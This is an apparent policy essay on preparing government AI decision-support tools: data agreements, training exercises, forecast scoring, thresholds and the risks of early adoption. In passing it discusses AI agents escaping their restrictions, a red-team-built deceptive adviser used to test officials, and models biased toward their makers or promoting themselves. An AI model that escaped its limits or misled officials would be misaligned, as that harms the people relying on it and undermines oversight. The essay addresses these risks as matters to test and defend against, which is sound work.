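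Text written after a cutoff date can get into a model's training data even when developers try to exclude it, because libraries misdate documents and editors add modern introductions to old books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes an attempt to train a model only on text from before 1931. The model still contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

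Models trained on old text are therefore better for testing methods than for testing a particular tool. Researchers could use them to learn, for example, whether arguments from historical analogy tend to improve long-range forecasts. The findings might not apply to much stronger models, and they would not show whether this year's model is trustworthy. To test that, Zhang and Stadie suggest comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended too early to include the answers. The comparison works only if the performance of both models, without having seen the answers, would change in the same way with the date of the event.

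Finnveden proposes training a large model on documents in date order, which would give researchers a series of versions whose knowledge ends at successively later dates. A company would have to decide to do this before starting a big training run, and would first want small trials showing that it did not harm the model. For this reason, it is one of the few kinds of work on the models themselves that should start early.

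### What to build now

The table applies the historical evidence to each component of decision-support capacity. A reusable shell is the software and contracts around a model, which stay in place when a better model replaces the current one.

| Component | What to do | Concrete form |
|---|---|---|
| Data stream | Build now | Agreements that give named investigators access to company records |
| Model | Wait | The best general model available when the emergency begins |
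| Trained people | Build now | Exercises in which officials use AI advice, some of it wrong |
| Formats and scoring | Build now | Sets of questions with baselines and rules for settling the answers |
| Decision threshold | Build now | A written rule that links an observed event to an action |
| Channel | Build a reusable shell | Secure systems and contracts that work with several suppliers' models |
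| Trust | Build now | An archive of AI advice, scored after the outcome |

Arranging data access is urgent because companies hold the records. After announcing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took eight days to agree terms with outside investigators. A standing agreement could list the records investigators would receive, set a 24-hour deadline, and limit what the company could remove from the investigators' report. Companies may not sign unless a law requires it. Both sides should also practise using the agreement, since they may discover that the company cannot retrieve the records in time.

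Exercises should teach officials when to doubt the AI as well as how to use it. Finnveden suggests asking a red team, people who try to make a system fail, to build an adviser that is as subtly misleading as possible. An agency could give this adviser to half of its officials and an honest one to the rest, then compare their decisions. If the misled officials noticed nothing, the agency would know not to rely on its staff to catch a deceptive model.

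Forecasters might be asked how many times a company's agents will gain unauthorised internet access next quarter, and told which records will settle the answer. Forecasts of rare events need separate scores. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50 per cent chance and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess at the others scores about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good at the others scores about 0.10. A government preparing for an emergency might prefer the first forecaster, but it would choose the second if it relied on the average score.

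MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a threshold that marks the start of very rapid AI progress, such as AI automating half of machine-learning researchers' labour. This would help officials recognise a gradual change, but they would still have to work out how to respond, and companies could argue for weeks about whether they had reached the threshold. It might be more useful to require a company to suspend a test within an hour of finding that agents have escaped their restrictions, and to specify which official decides whether it may resume. Officials would have to review such rules regularly as models change.

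To prepare the channel, a government can arrange confidentiality agreements with several AI companies, approve secure computers and train staff before it knows which model it will use. It then has to avoid designing everything around one supplier.

An archive of scored advice should record the model's version, the evidence it had, its forecast, what officials did and what happened. A new version has no record, and its makers may have trained it on the outcomes of old questions, which would make those questions an unfair test. But if the agency runs both versions on new questions, it can compare them within weeks or months, as hurricane forecasters did with Google DeepMind's model. The archive therefore keeps some of its value when the model changes.

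### The risks of building early

Forethought's main worry about early adoption is that people may come to trust a mediocre tool and keep using it after better ones appear, especially if it recommends itself. The tool could also be biased. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp* warns that developers have an incentive to train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. Elicit proposes testing directly for a related bias by checking whether a company's chatbot is more favorable to that company than to its rivals.

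Forethought replies that some tool will get a first-mover advantage anyway, so people who worry about this should not leave it to others to build that tool. That is a good reason to build a careful tool, but it does not oblige a government to commit to one. An agency can limit the danger by holding an open competition every year and publishing the scores. Hurricane forecasters learned from such scores in 2025 when to discount a familiar model. This does not work for a tool that judges contested political claims, because there may be no agreed answers to score it against. Governments have good reason not to adopt such a tool until outsiders can inspect how it reaches its judgements.

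Early builders may also prepare for the wrong question, as British planners did before COVID-19. A reusable shell reduces this risk because officials can ask a new model new questions, but the people who choose the data and the exercises still have to guess what will matter. If they expect agents to escape their restrictions, they may neglect the risk that a foreign state steals a model. An agency could ask outsiders to design some of its exercises and keep the subject secret from the system's builders.

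Another danger is false confidence. A tool's record on routine events is a poor guide to a first catastrophe, and it may also reflect luck. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who treats the result of a close election as certain and bases every other forecast on that guess. If the guess is right, this forecaster can beat a more honest one who allowed for both results. When many models compete, the winner is therefore likely to look better than it is. Testing over several separate periods reduces the effect of luck but takes longer. An agency should also state which kinds of question a record covers and treat the tool as untested on the rest.

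Finally, the same work could help people who want to mislead. Finnveden distinguishes AI's ability to persuade people of true things from its ability to persuade them of anything, and a system that writes more convincing briefings may be better at both. Builders can reply that advertisers and propagandists already have the money and motive to develop persuasive AI, so early work on reasoning tools adds little to their abilities. This reply is convincing for question sets, archives and source-checking, which mainly help people catch errors, but much less so for research into what makes an argument persuasive. To help tell the two abilities apart, Finnveden suggests asking people factual questions about a subject after they discuss related topics with an AI system. If they do worse than people who didn't talk to it, the system may be misleading them, however helpful they found it.
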